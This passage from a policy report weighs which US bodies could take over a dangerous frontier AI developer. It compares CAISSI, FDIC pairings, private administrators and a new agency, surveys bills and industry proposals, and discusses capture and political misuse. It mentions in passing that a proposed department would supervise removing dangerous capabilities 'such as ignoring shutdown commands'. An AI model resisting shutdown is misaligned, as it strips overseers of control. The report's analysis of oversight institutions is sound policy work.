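| Pay staff and suppliers, from Monday | Its finance team | The receiver | The administrator, with a government loan if needed | Its finance team |

A single enlarged body would have the shortest chain of command. If CAISSI had the job, its duty director could order the freeze and send in engineers without consulting another agency. But every existing body lacks at least half the necessary skills. Of the 46 permanent posts in the takeover team illustrated earlier, 29 are for engineers, security specialists, analysts and model evaluators. Only ten are for lawyers, finance and personnel staff, and contacts for customers and government. CAISSI could hire those ten fairly easily,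 but it would also need many of the 29, because its present staff are mostly evaluators. The FDIC would need all 29. CAISSI would also have to decide whether a model it had tested was now dangerous, so the official who made that decision should not be the one who ran the tests.

Combining several existing bodies would avoid some of this recruitment. The FDIC could act as receiver, for instance, with CAISI providing the technical team and an Energy Department laboratory storing the weights. Similarly, the FBI leads the response to a suspected nuclear device on American soil, while Energy Department scientists advise it and help make the device safe. The Economy Act lets one federal agency pay another for services, so the agencies could plan and train together before Congress had passed the takeover power.

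The main danger is that the two bodies disagree. At 2 a.m. on Saturday, the engineers might want to shut down the whole cloud account while the receiver wanted to keep the hospitals connected. A standing agreement would have to settle at least the following points:

- The technical body decides what is too dangerous to keep running, and the receiver decides everything to do with contracts and money.
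- One named official commands the operation on site, with a deputy for each shift.
- Each body reserves named people for the job, and neither can reassign them to another emergency without notice.
- The receiver pays the technical body's costs and accepts liability for what its staff do in good faith.
- The two bodies rehearse together several times a year at a developer's premises.

Even a detailed agreement would not be enough without the rehearsals. In 2023, the FDIC's two resolution divisions hindered each other's work although they belonged to the same agency.

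Licensed private administrators would work much like the insolvency firms in British special administration. The government would approve a few firms in advance, and a judge would appoint one of them when a developer failed. The firms would need engineers as well as accountants, and somebody would have to pay them to stay ready. Paying the illustrative team's 64 surge staff to practice for 20 days a year, at $5,000 per person per day, would cost $6.4 million a year. The government would need at least two such teams, in case one had worked for the failed developer or one of its competitors.

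This design would be slow on the Friday night, because nobody could enter the building until a judge had chosen an administrator. American law also limits what a private body can decide alone. In 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees stockbrokers, probably could not expel a firm before a government agency had reviewed the decision. A private administrator could therefore carry out a takeover but should not order it.

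A new agency could have the right powers, pay scales and secure buildings from the start, and it would not have previously approved the models it had to judge. But it might not be ready for years. The SRB gained its full powers in January 2016, about 18 months after the EU passed the law creating it, and was still short of staff nearly two years later. The Department of Homeland Security took only a few months to start work in 2003, because it absorbed all or part of 22 existing agencies. An AI agency could start almost as quickly if it took over CAISI's staff and borrowed receivers from the FDIC. In its first resolution, though, it would have the same people as the paired bodies, with less experience of working together.

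### What the current proposals would add

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a new Department of Artificial Intelligence. Their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced systems until the department sets safety rules (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Developers would then need federal approval before deploying such systems. Cappelletti gives the bill little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress.

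According to the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would monitor frontier systems throughout their lives. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. The listed powers do not include running a developer. Companies that break the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolving the company. The summary includes no provision for guarding the weights or looking after the customers of a company punished in this way, although that is when a receiver would be needed.

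The Trump administration has considered a much lighter model. In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a FINRA-like AI watchdog that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The story, reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), relied on unnamed sources. It was unclear how the government would fund the watchdog, what tests it would run or what the SEC would do.

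Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had published a similar plan days earlier. Under his plan, developers would submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

The administration later drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but the work stalled, according to the headline of The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. The idea returned with an accord between Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, reached shortly before the Super Intelligence Force began work. The accord encourages the companies to meet regularly to set safety standards. In the Council on Foreign Relations'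 *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, predicted that the Force's leader, Jay Clayton, would quietly let the companies form a self-regulatory body. Clayton oversaw FINRA as chairman of the SEC.

None of these versions includes the power to run a developer. In the Friday scenario, a watchdog of this kind could supply test results and people who knew the model, but it would have no right to enter the building.

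OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes enlarging CAISSI instead, with a permanent legal basis, flexible pay and access to classified computers. Once CAISSI had enough experts, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before public release. But CAISSI could only recommend changes, and if it missed its deadline, a developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI sensibly argues that a young institution should take on new duties gradually, though as a developer it also benefits if companies keep control of release decisions. Its plan would still help a future resolution authority, because developers would have to protect unreleased weights and report unauthorised access to them.

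Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would go further by letting senior officials named in the law halt a developer's activities, including its internal use of a model, or recall a model from customers. Their order would lapse after 72 hours unless they had asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. An order issued at 7 p.m. on the Friday would last until 7 p.m. on Monday, long enough to prepare a proper case for the judge.

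But the order would still depend on the developer's managers to carry it out, and in the scenario they have already refused to disconnect their computers. ARI's plan has no receiver to replace them, but it does provide for a standing team of government examiners at each developer, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. These examiners could guide a takeover team through the developer's systems. ARI leaves open whether one authority or several should do the work, so its plan could fit either an enlarged body or a pair of bodies.

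New Consensus's draft for an "FDIC-Tech" is the only one of these proposals that would let a public body run a developer, and it covers only financial failure.

### Capture by industry

Critics of an industry-funded watchdog fear capture, in which the companies it oversees come to control it. The Council on Foreign Relations article on designing a regulator compares such a watchdog to the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory bodies but not as a replacement for public oversight. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, wants developers' decisions to serve the public interest.

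FINRA's defenders can point out that its board must have more public members than industry ones, but the Council on Foreign Relations paper argues that public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. A single firm is also unlikely to dominate FINRA because it has thousands of members, whereas six companies signed the AI accord.

Capture could distort an industry body's takeover decisions in two directions. The body might protect a failing member for too long because a takeover would embarrass the whole industry. Or the other members might support a takeover too readily, since most of them compete with the failing company and would gain its customers. An industry body should therefore neither decide whether to take over a developer nor choose the buyer.

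Industry could still help with less sensitive work. The Council on Foreign Relations proposal would pay for writing safety standards with money from neutral sources and let companies fund shared testing tools. ARI would eventually allow private firms to examine developers alongside the government. Developers would pay these firms through a fund that the regulator controls, and no firm could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. The firms would rotate, their staff would face limits on moving to the companies they examined, and the government would always do some examinations itself. Most of these rules would also suit private administrators, but the revenue cap would not, because an administrator may work for only one failed developer in a decade.

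### Political misuse

The opposite fear is that politicians would control the authority. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that since Slaughter every proposed AI regulator would ultimately answer to an official whom the president can fire. His examples are Sanders's department, an office proposed by Senator John Thune that could block releases, and the Treasury's watchdog, which in his account would report to a Treasury official. He says that only the Federal Reserve is exempt. The Supreme Court did not go that far, because it left open whether some specialised courts and lower-ranking officials are also exempt, but his claim is a reasonable guide to how any new agency would be treated.

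Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would instead copy the system for international accounting standards. The accounting profession set up a standards committee in 1973, which became a board independent of the industry that paid for it in 2001. Board members work full-time and give up their ties to firms, and since 2009 securities regulators have been able to veto appointments. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards. An AI board would write safety standards, and independent auditors would check that each developer followed them.

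This would keep the White House out of routine safety work, and the standards could include what a takeover team would need, such as an inventory of weights and a tested handover manual. But accounting standards do not need emergency enforcement. In a takeover, someone with legal authority would have to stop the transfers and replace the managers, so the strongest powers would still be open to misuse.

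Judges are the best remaining protection, because they have life tenure and the president cannot replace them. A judge could both confirm the takeover and appoint the person who runs the company. A court could choose a private administrator with no government career to protect, which partly makes up for private administrators' slowness. The president might still be able to dismiss that person afterwards. The Congressional Research Service notes that Slaughter may have unsettled the legal position of lower-ranking officials, including those whom courts appoint. That uncertainty might not apply to an administrator who was only a contractor, but lawyers for a president who wanted control would probably argue that it did.

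The law could also reduce what a president would gain from a takeover. It could bar every government department from using the developer's models or reading its users' conversations while the authority was in charge, and require an independent on-site monitor to report any breach directly to the judge. An administration that wanted a model for its own purposes would then have less reason to declare the developer dangerous.
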